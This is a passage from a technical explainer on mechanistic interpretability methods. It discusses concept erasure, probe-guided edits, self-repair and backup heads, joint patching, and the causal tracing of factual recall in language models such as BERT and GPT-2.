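Here m is the largest possible distance from the original probabilities. If an edit changes the probabilities for another property from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.3, m is 0.9, and the selectivity is about 0.67. Canby and colleagues combine completeness C and selectivity S into a reliability score, the harmonic mean 2CS/(C + S). With a completeness of 0.8, this edit would have a reliability of about 0.73. An edit that did nothing would have perfect selectivity but a completeness near 0, so its reliability would also be near 0.

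They tested six methods on BERT, an encoder that predicts missing words. The task was to choose the verb in sentences such as "The boy with the keys … the door". The target variable was whether the subject ("boy") was singular or plural, and the methods were supposed to change it without changing the number of the noun just before the gap ("keys"). The table gives the results for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

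| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Changes the value, using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes the value, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Changes the value, using a nonlinear probe | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Changes the value, using a nonlinear probe | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removes the value | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
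| RLACE | Removes the value | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The three methods with nonlinear probes were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. INLP and RLACE came last in nearly every layer. FGSM and PGD at layer 4 had the best scores overall, so Canby and colleagues suggest that nonlinear edits in early layers may be the most effective.

The low scores for removal may partly come from the measure. English has no noun that is neither singular nor plural, so the validation probes' training data contained no examples of what a successful removal should look like. Canby and colleagues consider this a likely explanation. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, avoids the problem by testing removal only on variables for which absence is a real value, such as whether a patient has a symptom.

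### Looking beyond the edited vector

The validation probes in this study read only the edited vector at the gap. In the last layer this is enough, because BERT predicts the missing word from that vector alone. AlterRep's perfect completeness in that layer also matched BERT's behavior. BERT chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time before the edit and almost always chose the wrong one after it.

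At layer 4, the same score is much weaker evidence that the edit set the variable. The position of "boy" still holds the original grammatical number, and eight more layers can copy it into the gap. An edit could therefore have perfect completeness at layer 4 and no effect on the verb. The high scores for early layers show that the edits changed the vector as intended, but not that they set the variable.

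The remedy is to train validation probes for other positions and later layers, and to apply them all to the patched run. In the Marie and Clara example, a probe at "doctor" would still detect Marie right after the patch at the first position, which points to early copying. If the patched position holds Clara at first and Marie a few layers later, the likely cause is re-reading.

The results for Laya showed that a network may not use everything a probe can find, so if a probe finds the old value at a position, the researcher should add that position to the patch and measure the leak again. If the leak falls, later components were using the information there. Probes can also fail on patched runs, because they were trained on ordinary activations and a patch may produce activations unlike those. A probe that finds nothing is therefore weaker evidence that the patch was complete than a leak of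 0.

### Two encodings in one vector

A single vector can hold the same information twice. This doesn't affect a patch that replaces the whole vector, but it can affect an edit guided by a probe, because the probe may have learned to use one encoding while the network uses the other. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, suspected that this mismatch had caused earlier studies to miss the role of grammar in language models.

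They first tested for the redundancy in three versions of BERT. They split each vector at layer 4 into two halves of 384 numbers and estimated, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), how much information each half carried about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree.

| Version of BERT | First half | Second half | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Trained to answer questions | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
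| Trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

The original model's vectors carried 2.7 nats, hardly more than their second half alone. They would have carried 4.8 nats if the two halves held separate information. The estimator gives lower bounds, so the exact overlap is uncertain, but the redundancy appeared in all three versions.

Tucker and colleagues' solution was the dropout probe. A random part of each vector is blanked out during training, so the probe has to learn every encoding of the sentence's grammatical structure instead of relying on one. To make an edit, the researchers turned the blanking off and adjusted the vector by gradient descent until the probe predicted a different structure.

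In the original BERT, edits guided by ordinary depth probes had little or no effect on the predicted words, while edits guided by dropout probes had a much larger effect. Earlier work had found no sign that the question-answering version used grammar. Tucker and colleagues gave it ambiguous texts such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" Changing the encoded structure with dropout probes clearly shifted its answers. Inserting the correct structure at layer 4 also improved its performance on a set of 288 difficult questions.

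Dropout probes don't deal with copies at other positions. For the question-answering model, the researchers edited only the ambiguous sentence and left the question's vectors unchanged. BERT has no causal mask, so the question's tokens could already have copied information about the sentence. Such copying would explain why edits in earlier layers typically had larger effects, but there are other possible explanations.

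### Erased information that comes back

Information removed at one layer can still be recovered from subsequent layers. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from BERT's vectors with INLP, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes the directions it uses. They then trained new classifiers on the subsequent layers. These classifiers were only about 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than normal when the information had been removed at one of the first seven layers, but about 17 to 46 points less accurate when it had been removed at a later layer.

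The information may have come from somewhere other than a copy at another word. INLP removes only what a linear classifier can read, so the vectors may have kept the information in a nonlinear form. The researchers also left BERT's special marker tokens unedited. The words themselves were still in the input, and a word often reveals its part of speech. When the experiment was run with each word hidden, removal at layer 2 was much harder to reverse, and the later classifiers reached only 33% to 42%.

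INLP also deletes much more than the property it targets. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the study with newer methods. Removing grammatical relations with INLP cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 9%, but removing the same number of random directions cut it to 5%, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of grammatical information. LEACE, which makes the smallest edit needed to defeat every linear classifier, lowered accuracy to 87%, against 94% for its random control. Removing detailed parts of speech with LEACE lowered accuracy to 71%, while the random control left it at 94%.

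An erasure can fail to last even when it covers every position. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) describes using LEACE to remove a measure of an object's spatial extent from every token after one of the network's first blocks. After one more attention step, a linear probe could read the property almost as well as before. Since the edit covered every position, the information must have survived in some other form. The eraser guaranteed only that no linear probe could read the property from the average of all token vectors, so the individual vectors could still contain it. According to the study, these results show what a probe can decode, but not whether the network rebuilt the erased representation or formed a new one.

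Edits to a network's weights can also be incomplete. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) reports that methods for erasing knowledge concentrate on the MLPs and overlook the knowledge in the token embeddings, the vectors a model starts from. Adding embedding edits to existing methods reduced the accuracy that the model regained through retraining by up to 33%.

### Erasing at every layer

If later layers restore what an edit removed, the researcher can repeat the edit at each of them. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues introduced this as concept scrubbing. It works through the network in order:

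1. Collect the first layer's activations on a large sample of text and fit an eraser to them.
2. Apply the eraser, and pass the edited activations on to the next layer.
3. Fit a new eraser to the activations that result, and continue in the same way to the last layer.

The order in which the erasers are fitted matters because each edit changes what the later layers compute. Erasers fitted separately to the unedited network might miss information that reappears in a new form.

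Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven language models and measured their prediction error in bits per byte of text. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions at every layer.

| Model | No edit | Random erasure | Part of speech erased | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
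| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The models clearly depended on the erased information. But the size of the effect is hard to interpret, because both Pythia models in the table ended up worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Losing part-of-speech information alone shouldn't make a model that bad, so the repeated edits probably disrupted other computations too.

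Scrubbing also casts doubt on an earlier result in the same paper. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT one layer at a time, the effects were mild up to layer 8 and largest at layer 11. They took this to suggest that the causal effect of parts of speech is concentrated in layer 11. Another possible explanation, based on Elazar and colleagues' results, is that BERT recovers the information after an early edit but has too few layers left to do so after a late one.

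In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) applied scrubbing to small transformers trained to translate sentences or convert them into logical formulas. They had isolated a part of each network that handled a new sentence structure with about 91% accuracy. Erasing phrase boundaries or grammatical relations at every layer reduced this accuracy to almost zero, except when grammatical relations were erased from the translation network. They conclude that the networks also use a method that doesn't rely on grammar. Incomplete erasure could also leave some accuracy, because scrubbing removes only what linear classifiers can read.

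Nonlinear encodings are harder to remove than linear ones. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) presents LEOPARD, a method that almost fully removed gender from a set of word vectors, but concepts became harder to recover only as the method kept fewer dimensions. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can prevent every nonlinear probe from recovering a concept without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. Replacing whole vectors with activations from a source run avoids this difficulty at the patched sites, because it overwrites every encoding there.

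## Reading a null or partial effect

Many patches change the output only slightly or not at all. There are four common explanations:

- The site plays no role in the behavior.
- A copy of the old value survived at another site.
- Later components changed their output and made up for the patch.
- The model's scores changed, but the output measure was already close to its limit.

Measuring the leak can't distinguish these explanations, because when the base and source inputs differ only in the target variable, a small normalized effect always means a leak close to 1.

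A saturated measure is the easiest explanation to rule out. Suppose the logit difference between the right answer and the alternative is 10 in the base run, 6 after the patch and −10 in the source run. The patch has moved the difference a fifth of the way to its source value. But if the researcher converts the two scores to probabilities, the right answer's probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.9975, a normalized effect of about 0.002. The top answer also stays the same. Researchers who have stored the scores can recompute the effect as a logit difference without new runs.

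Whether a site plays a role depends on which inputs the researcher compares. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) identified twelve neurons that strongly affected a small Qwen model's answers to questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero lowered the right answer's lead by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the neurons had nearly the same values for every question. Before interpreting a null result, the researcher should check how far the patch moved the activation.

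A site can also affect a later component without affecting the output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this with a hiker who ducks because a boulder is rolling toward him and survives because he ducks. He would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a site in a network may have two later effects that cancel. Measuring how the patch changes individual later components would reveal that the site is in use.

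### Overdetermination and preemption

Interpretability experiments usually rely on a counterfactual definition of causation, in which A causes B if B would not have happened without A. This definition can miss causes in cases of overdetermination, where an effect has several causes and each would have been enough on its own. Mueller uses a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time and it breaks. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so neither throw counts as a cause under this definition.

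In Mueller's version for networks, two neurons each push a third close to its maximum activity, so removing either one barely lowers that activity. Reader B in the toy model, which takes the maximum of two copies, behaves the same way.

In preemption, one cause keeps another from acting. For example, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's would have broken a moment later. Mueller writes that simple ablation (disabling one component at a time) would find the component in Suzy's role and miss the backup component in Billy's. This is true only if the backup is imperfect, because a perfect backup would leave the output unchanged and ablation would miss both components.

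Copied information resembles overdetermination, because all the copies exist before the researcher intervenes. In self-repair, a backup contributes only in response to the intervention, which is closer to preemption.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found an early case of self-repair in GPT-2 small. In the task with John and Mary, attention heads called name movers copy to the output the name that occurs only once. When the researchers disabled these heads, other heads that normally don't copy the name took over. The paper calls them backup name movers.

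The backups are very effective. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that disabling the three main name movers changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Disabling them together with eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behavior in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. On 1,209 factual prompts, they compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score of the predicted token while everything else stays fixed. To measure the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt, let the later layers respond, and recorded the change in the score. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect in most layers, although they had expected it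 to be at least as large because removing a layer can also disrupt later ones.

In one example, replacing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the predicted token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because their model was trained without it.

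Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text and replaced the output of one attention head at a time. They define it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's score, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the score but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied so much between tokens that replacing a helpful head sometimes raised the score.

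Part of this repair involves no backup at all. Before the model computes its scores, a normalization step divides the final vector by S, a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so dividing by the new, smaller number S′ enlarges whatever remains:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the right token's score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's effect. A logit difference is less affected because the rescaling applies to the gap between two scores, which is usually much smaller than the score itself. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough indication, that normalization offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

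Another part of the repair comes from neurons that partly cancel what earlier components wrote. If a head adds x to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. This cancellation makes the head's total effect smaller than its direct effect, but it doesn't make a patch incomplete. If the head contributes nothing in the source run, the neuron subtracts nothing there either, so the patched run matches the source run and the normalized effect is 1.

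### Freezing later components

A researcher can test whether later components compensated for a patch by repeating the patch with those components frozen at their outputs from the base run. If the effect grows, they had compensated. If the effect was small because the patch missed a copy of the information, freezing them changes nothing, since that copy already has its base-run value.

Two toy circuits show the difference. Let p be the value at the patched site and q the value at another site. Both are 1 in the base run and 0 in the source run.

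two copies: output = max(p, q)

backup: output = p + r, where r = max(q − p, 0)

The backup r is 0 in ordinary runs and makes up the difference when p is less than q. Since p + max(q − p, 0) equals max(p, q), the two circuits have the same output for every combination of p and q. Patching those two sites therefore can't distinguish the circuits, but freezing r can. The table also includes a circuit that ignores p and outputs q.

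| Patch, inserting the source value | p plays no role | Two copies | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| q | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| p and q | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p, with later components except the final reader frozen | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The components that carry the patch's effect to the output have to stay unfrozen. Rushing and Nanda could freeze everything after the head because the head writes directly to the vector that produces the scores. But if a researcher patches an earlier position, attention has to carry the change to the final position, so freezing all the later attention layers would always give an effect of 0. It is better to freeze one layer or head at a time. The effect grows if the frozen component had been compensating for the patch and shrinks if it had been passing the new value on.

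Rushing and Nanda also froze the later components with and without the normalization step to isolate that step's contribution. Gong and colleagues disabled the name movers and held the heads they had identified as backups at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell sharply, which confirmed that those heads had compensated for the disabled name movers.

A backup that restores an old value has to read it from somewhere. In the toy circuit, r reads q, so patching both p and q is complete even though the backup can still respond. Backup name movers should likewise copy the new name if a patch has replaced every copy of the old one before they read it. A researcher who wants to set the name therefore needs to patch all its copies, but doesn't need to disable every head that might act as a backup.

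Newer work questions whether self-repair is really a response. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four language models to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the signal in these neurons in steps and measured the contribution E of later components, which followed a straight line:

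E = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 at the signal's normal value, 0 halfway to its value for the opposite answer, and −1 at that value. "Own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal. Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope γ clearly different from zero, and 52 of those had a negative slope, meaning they counteract the signal in normal operation. The contribution of a component that switches on only when the signal is lost would instead stay flat and then rise. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads tested on the task with Mary and John followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

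Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the apparent repair is the release of an opposition that was already there. They tested only one task in the four larger models, and a straight line over this range doesn't rule out other smooth curves. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, possibly because swapping a signal for its opposite, unlike deleting it, doesn't necessarily shorten the vector.

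The freezing test still works if they are right, because the component's output changes after the patch, even though the coupling existed before it. A copy's content stays the same.

### Noising and denoising

With reader B, noising one copy (replacing a 1 with a 0) has no effect, while denoising one copy (replacing a 0 with a 1) restores the full output.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that noising tests whether an activation is necessary for a behavior, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient. Noising therefore misses the inputs of an "or" gate, and denoising misses those of an "and" gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a gate that sums its inputs, and both methods detect those inputs.

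In their example of an "and" gate, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together. The altered prompt has random words in their place. Noising shows that the head, both words and the neuron are all necessary. Denoising either word alone has no effect, but denoising only the neuron's output restores the answer, because that output already reflects everything before it.

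Heimersheim and Nanda treat backup heads as "or" gates that lose some of the signal. If a head raises a score by X and its backup restores 0.7X, noising the head still lowers the score by 0.3X. A partial effect can therefore come from an important component with a good backup, and a researcher who keeps only components with large effects may discard it.

### Patching both sites at once

The joint-patch test compares the effect of patching two sites together with the sum of their separate effects. Suppose two positions hold copies of v, and write f(x₁, x₂) for the output. To keep the arithmetic simple, let f(1, 1) = 1 in the base run and f(0, 0) = 0 in the source run. The effects of inserting 0s are

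site 1 alone: 1 − f(0, 1)

site 2 alone: 1 − f(1, 0)

both sites: 1

Subtracting the two single effects from the joint effect gives the interaction:

interaction = f(0, 1) + f(1, 0) − 1

Reader A averages the copies, so both mixed states give 0.5 and the interaction is 0. For reader B, both mixed states give 1 and the interaction is 1. Reader B is an extreme case of a saturating reader, which produces most of its normal output from one copy. If the output is 0.8 with one copy left, each single patch has an effect of 0.2, and the joint effect of 1 exceeds the sum of the two single effects by 0.6.

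The interaction changes sign when the researcher inserts the signal instead of removing it. Inserting 1s into a run where both copies are 0 gives single effects of f(1, 0) and f(0, 1) and a joint effect of 1, so the interaction is 1 − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1). A joint effect larger than the sum of the single effects is therefore evidence of redundant copies only if the researcher removed the signal.

When two sites are in series, so that the first passes the value to the second and the output depends only on the second, patching either one has the full effect. Patching both adds nothing, whichever value the researcher inserts. The table gives the effects of patching site 1, site 2 and both, in that order.

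| How the sites reach the output | Inserting 0s (noising) | Interaction | Inserting 1s (denoising) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (reader A) | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0 |
| Maximum, or "or" gate (reader B) | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | −1 |
| Minimum, or "and" gate | 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| In series | 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 1, 1, 1 | −1 |

Noising alone can't distinguish the last two rows, and denoising alone can't distinguish sites in series from an "or" gate. Running both tests distinguishes all four rows.

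Patching components one at a time can't replace patching them jointly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect contains interactions that no measurement of one component at a time can detect. Researchers often choose a set of components by their individual scores, but those scores need not predict the effect of patching the set. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) examined 185 pairs of attention-layer outputs from three language models. Joint patches usually constrained a possible interaction much more tightly than single patches did, though the study didn't test whether the models had such interactions.

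Testing every pair is slow, with 561 pairs for 34 sites, and it can still miss redundancy. If three positions hold copies and the reader takes the maximum, removing any two has no effect. Gong and colleagues avoid searching all combinations by starting from a set of components already known to matter. For each other component u, they compute

growth = size of u's effect after removing the known set − size of u's effect in the intact model

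In GPT-2 small, they removed the three main name movers and ranked the remaining heads by this growth. The ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Removing three other heads did similar damage, but the score fell to about 0.40, so the backups are specific to the name movers.

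They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in the intact model. But their method only works if the set to remove is already known, and Mueller points out that with overdetermined causes it may not be obvious where to start.

### Redundancy in a jet tagger

Rai and Ganguly (2026) interpret the joint-patch test in the opposite way. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, they trained a small transformer to recognize jets of particles produced by top quarks, then disabled pairs of attention heads by setting their outputs to zero. When disabling both heads did less damage than the sum of the damage from disabling each one alone, they inferred that the heads were redundant and that one partly compensates when the other is missing.

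Compensation should have the opposite effect. If one head takes over when another is disabled, disabling either alone does little damage but disabling both does a lot, so the joint damage exceeds the sum of the individual damages. Gong and colleagues found this for the name movers and their backups.

The numbers for heads in the same layer also look wrong. Rai and Ganguly report the sum of the two heads' separate damages for every pair, which is enough to work out the damage from each head.

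| Heads | First head alone | Second head alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, heads 1 and 2 | 1.51 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Layer 1, heads 0 and 3 | 0.74 | 1.50 | 0.74 |
| Layer 1, heads 1 and 3 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 0.64 |
| Layer 1, heads 0 and 1 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In all four pairs, disabling both heads did exactly as much damage as disabling the less important one alone. A natural explanation is a coding error in which disabling a second head in a layer switches the first one back on. The result is very unlikely to be a property of the network. Heads in the same layer wrote similar outputs (cosine similarity 0.92 for the pair in layer 0), but that doesn't show that either can replace the other.

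Pairs from different layers don't have this problem. Disabling head 1 in layer 0 together with any one of the three layer 1 heads did 0.31 to 0.44 less damage than the sum of the damage from disabling each alone. The likely reason is that the heads are partly in series, since Rai and Ganguly's patches show that the layer 0 head feeds all three layer 1 heads.

### A null at every layer

When no single-layer patch works, this does not necessarily mean that the computation is spread over many layers. Marín (2026) does not draw that conclusion in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*. He added a right or a wrong one-token answer to 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, then patched the residual stream from the right-answer run into the wrong-answer run, one layer at a time.

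In LLaMA-2 13B, the average recovery was about 0. In Mistral 7B, it was 0.32 on one type of question, with a standard deviation of 0.96, and near 0 on the others. Marín writes that many small contributions could explain these results, but so could a localized mechanism that the patches failed to detect. He proposes patching several consecutive layers to help decide between these explanations.

His caution is justified, but the null result seems to come from an error in the patching code. The two runs differ only in their last token, like the paired Othello games that differed only in the latest move. Overwriting the whole vector at that position, at any layer, should therefore reproduce the source run's output. If the patch covered that position, as Marín's description suggests, recovery should have been 1 at every layer, but it was near 0.

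A third model, StableLM-2 1.6B, recovered the answer at every layer, including the first. Marín excluded it, reasoning that a valid patch can't restore the answer from the input to the first layer. For these inputs, a valid patch should restore it, although the average recovery of 1.38 on one group of questions remains unexplained. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence for either distributed or localized processing.

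### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz tested for redundancy more exhaustively, with questions that require two steps. One was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, then from Simba to Scar. For each question, he chose twelve neurons and patched them at the last token with their values from a question about the first step alone, such as who the main character is. In most cases the model then ranked the intermediate answer, such as Simba, above the right one. Patching twelve random neurons never had this effect.

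He then patched all 4,096 subsets of each group. In many cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

| Model | Questions on which the full group changed the answer | Of these, questions with two separate subsets that each did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

The neurons' effects mostly added up, although this looks like overdetermination. The sum of their individual effects, after rescaling, explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons clearly departed from additivity. The subsets' effects were about 20% smaller than the unscaled sum.

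Counting changed answers can make additive effects look redundant. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 and intervening on each of twelve neurons lowers that lead by 0.5. Intervening on any five changes the answer, and the twelve include two separate sets of five, even though each neuron always has the same effect. Yavuz's results fit this explanation. Separate subsets that each changed the answer existed for 13 of 15 questions on which the right answer's lead was below 4, but for only 4 of 13 with a larger lead. He chose the cutoff of 4 after looking at some of the data, so the exact contrast is tentative.

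Mueller concedes that when several components contribute to the same result, their effects will often add up, so single-site patching can still detect each one. He also notes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

Yavuz's experiment only partly supports the first point, because he chose the neurons by their measured or estimated individual effects. A neuron whose contribution is fully redundant has no individual effect, so he probably would not have chosen it. The name movers and their backups show that strongly non-additive effects occur, at least for self-repair.

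Rushing and Nanda argue that researchers looking for a circuit can tolerate some self-repair, since they only need to know which components matter, and the important ones usually stand out. Mueller thinks accepting even a few missed components is risky, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. Patching one site at a time would then consistently miss the more redundant kinds.

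## How missed copies distort claims about where facts are stored

A localization claim is a claim that a model holds or computes some information at particular sites or in particular components. One of the best-known is that language models store facts in the MLPs of their middle layers and retrieve them at the last token of the subject's name. Much of the evidence comes from patching a single position, so it depends on what the other positions held during the patch.

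### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) based the claim on a method they called causal tracing. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, using 1,000 prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". Causal tracing is a form of denoising, with the model's normal run as the source. In the base run, the researchers added random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. A site's effect is how much restoring its normal vector raises the probability of that answer.

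The noise lowered that probability from 27.0% to about 8.5% on average. Restoring the last subject token after layer 15 raised it by 8.7 percentage points, a normalized effect of about 0.47. The final position also had a strong effect in the last layers, as expected, because the model produces its answer there.

Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer did almost nothing, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighboring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the best window of MLPs added 6.6 points, while attention added only 1.6.

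They then restored whole vectors at that token while keeping the outputs of its later MLPs fixed at their values from the noised run. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, but vectors from higher layers kept most of it. Freezing attention instead did not cause this change. They concluded that middle MLPs look up facts about the subject, and that attention in the upper layers copies the result to the last position.

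Much of the evidence for where the fact is stored comes from the freezing test. Restoring a vector brings back the subject's name, which the noise had hidden, so a large effect from restoring it doesn't alone show that the model has already retrieved the fact.

The restoration is also incomplete because the other subject tokens stay noised, and later positions keep any information copied from the noised subject before layer 15. Even when the researchers picked the best layer separately for each prompt, restoring the last subject token recovered only about 0.6 of the total effect. The rest may depend on information at other positions.

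### Windows, noise and the choice of measure

Restoring a window of layers can have an effect that restoring any one of them alone does not, as with the inputs of an "and" gate. Zhang and Nanda compared windows with single layers in GPT-2 XL. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers, the highest effect was respectively 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The largest single-layer effect, at layer 15, was fairly weak.

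Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons why restoring a window of MLP layers can have a larger effect than restoring the layers one at a time. The layers may jointly perform a step that none can do alone, or the window may keep corrupted information from entering between the restored layers. When only one layer is restored, the next MLP still receives a partly noised vector and adds a partly noised output. They advise trying single layers first and treating the result for a window as a joint effect.

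A window also blurs the location. Meng and colleagues' windows ran from four layers below the plotted layer to five above it. If only layer 17 mattered, every window plotted at layers 12 to 21 would include it, so the map would show a band ten layers wide.

The noise also made the peak more pronounced. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts to swap one subject for a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. The middle MLPs showed a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it hardly stood out with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They don't conclude that the results with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping gave the sharper peak.

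Even the importance of the last subject token depends on how it is measured. Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP effects over all layers at that token and divided the result by the same sum for the middle tokens of the name.

| How they altered the subject | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped it for a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

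When noise was used and the logit difference was measured, the middle tokens had the larger total. One likely reason is that probability exaggerates differences between sites. While the right answer is still improbable, raising its score by 1 multiplies its probability by about 2.7, and raising it by 3 multiplies it by about 20. So a site with three times the effect on the score appears to have about eleven times the effect on the probability. A map based on probability can therefore make a moderately important site look negligible.

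### When the information leaves the subject

Restoring a vector shows that the answer can be recovered from that location, but it doesn't show at which layers the information moves to other positions. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied this by blocking attention from the last position to chosen tokens, over windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, which has 28 layers.

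Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation (such as "is owned by"), in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. The last position evidently receives information about the relation before information about the subject.

These results support part of the original claim. If the last position could still attend to the last subject token, blocking the rest of the name usually left the prediction intact. If the last position could attend only to another subject token, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%.

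Facts seem to be stored in the weights of early MLPs and late attention heads as well as in the middle MLPs. Geva and colleagues decoded the vector at the last subject token into words and measured the share related to the subject. Disabling early MLPs at that token reduced this share by about 88%, while disabling attention reduced it by less than 30%. They also found late attention heads whose weights link subjects directly to answers. In GPT-2 XL, such a head existed in 30.2% of the cases where an attention layer's output already pointed to the right answer.

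Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at once to reduce the chance that information had crossed at an unblocked layer. Their blocks also did some unrelated damage, because predictions got worse whenever the last position couldn't attend to the first token of the text, whatever that token was. When they left the first token unblocked, blocking the subject lowered the prediction's probability by at most 40% instead of 60%.

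*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) reports the same handover in a patching experiment. Agarwal patched either the entity's token or the final token in 83 pairs of prompts that differed only in the entity, such as prompts about the capitals of France and Japan. In early and middle layers, patching the entity's token changed the answer to the other entity's in 90% to 100% of cases, while patching the final token did so in about 2.4%. In late layers, patching the final token changed the answer in 88% to 97% of cases, while patching the entity's token did so in 2% to 4%.

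The table also includes a separate test that changed the relation, such as from a country's capital to its language. A patch at the final token counts as effective from the first tested layer where it succeeded in more than 40% of cases, provided it also did so at the next tested layer.

| Model | Layers | Final token controls the relation from | Final token controls the entity from | Final token overtakes the entity's token at |
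|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 18–20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 20–22 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 24–26 |

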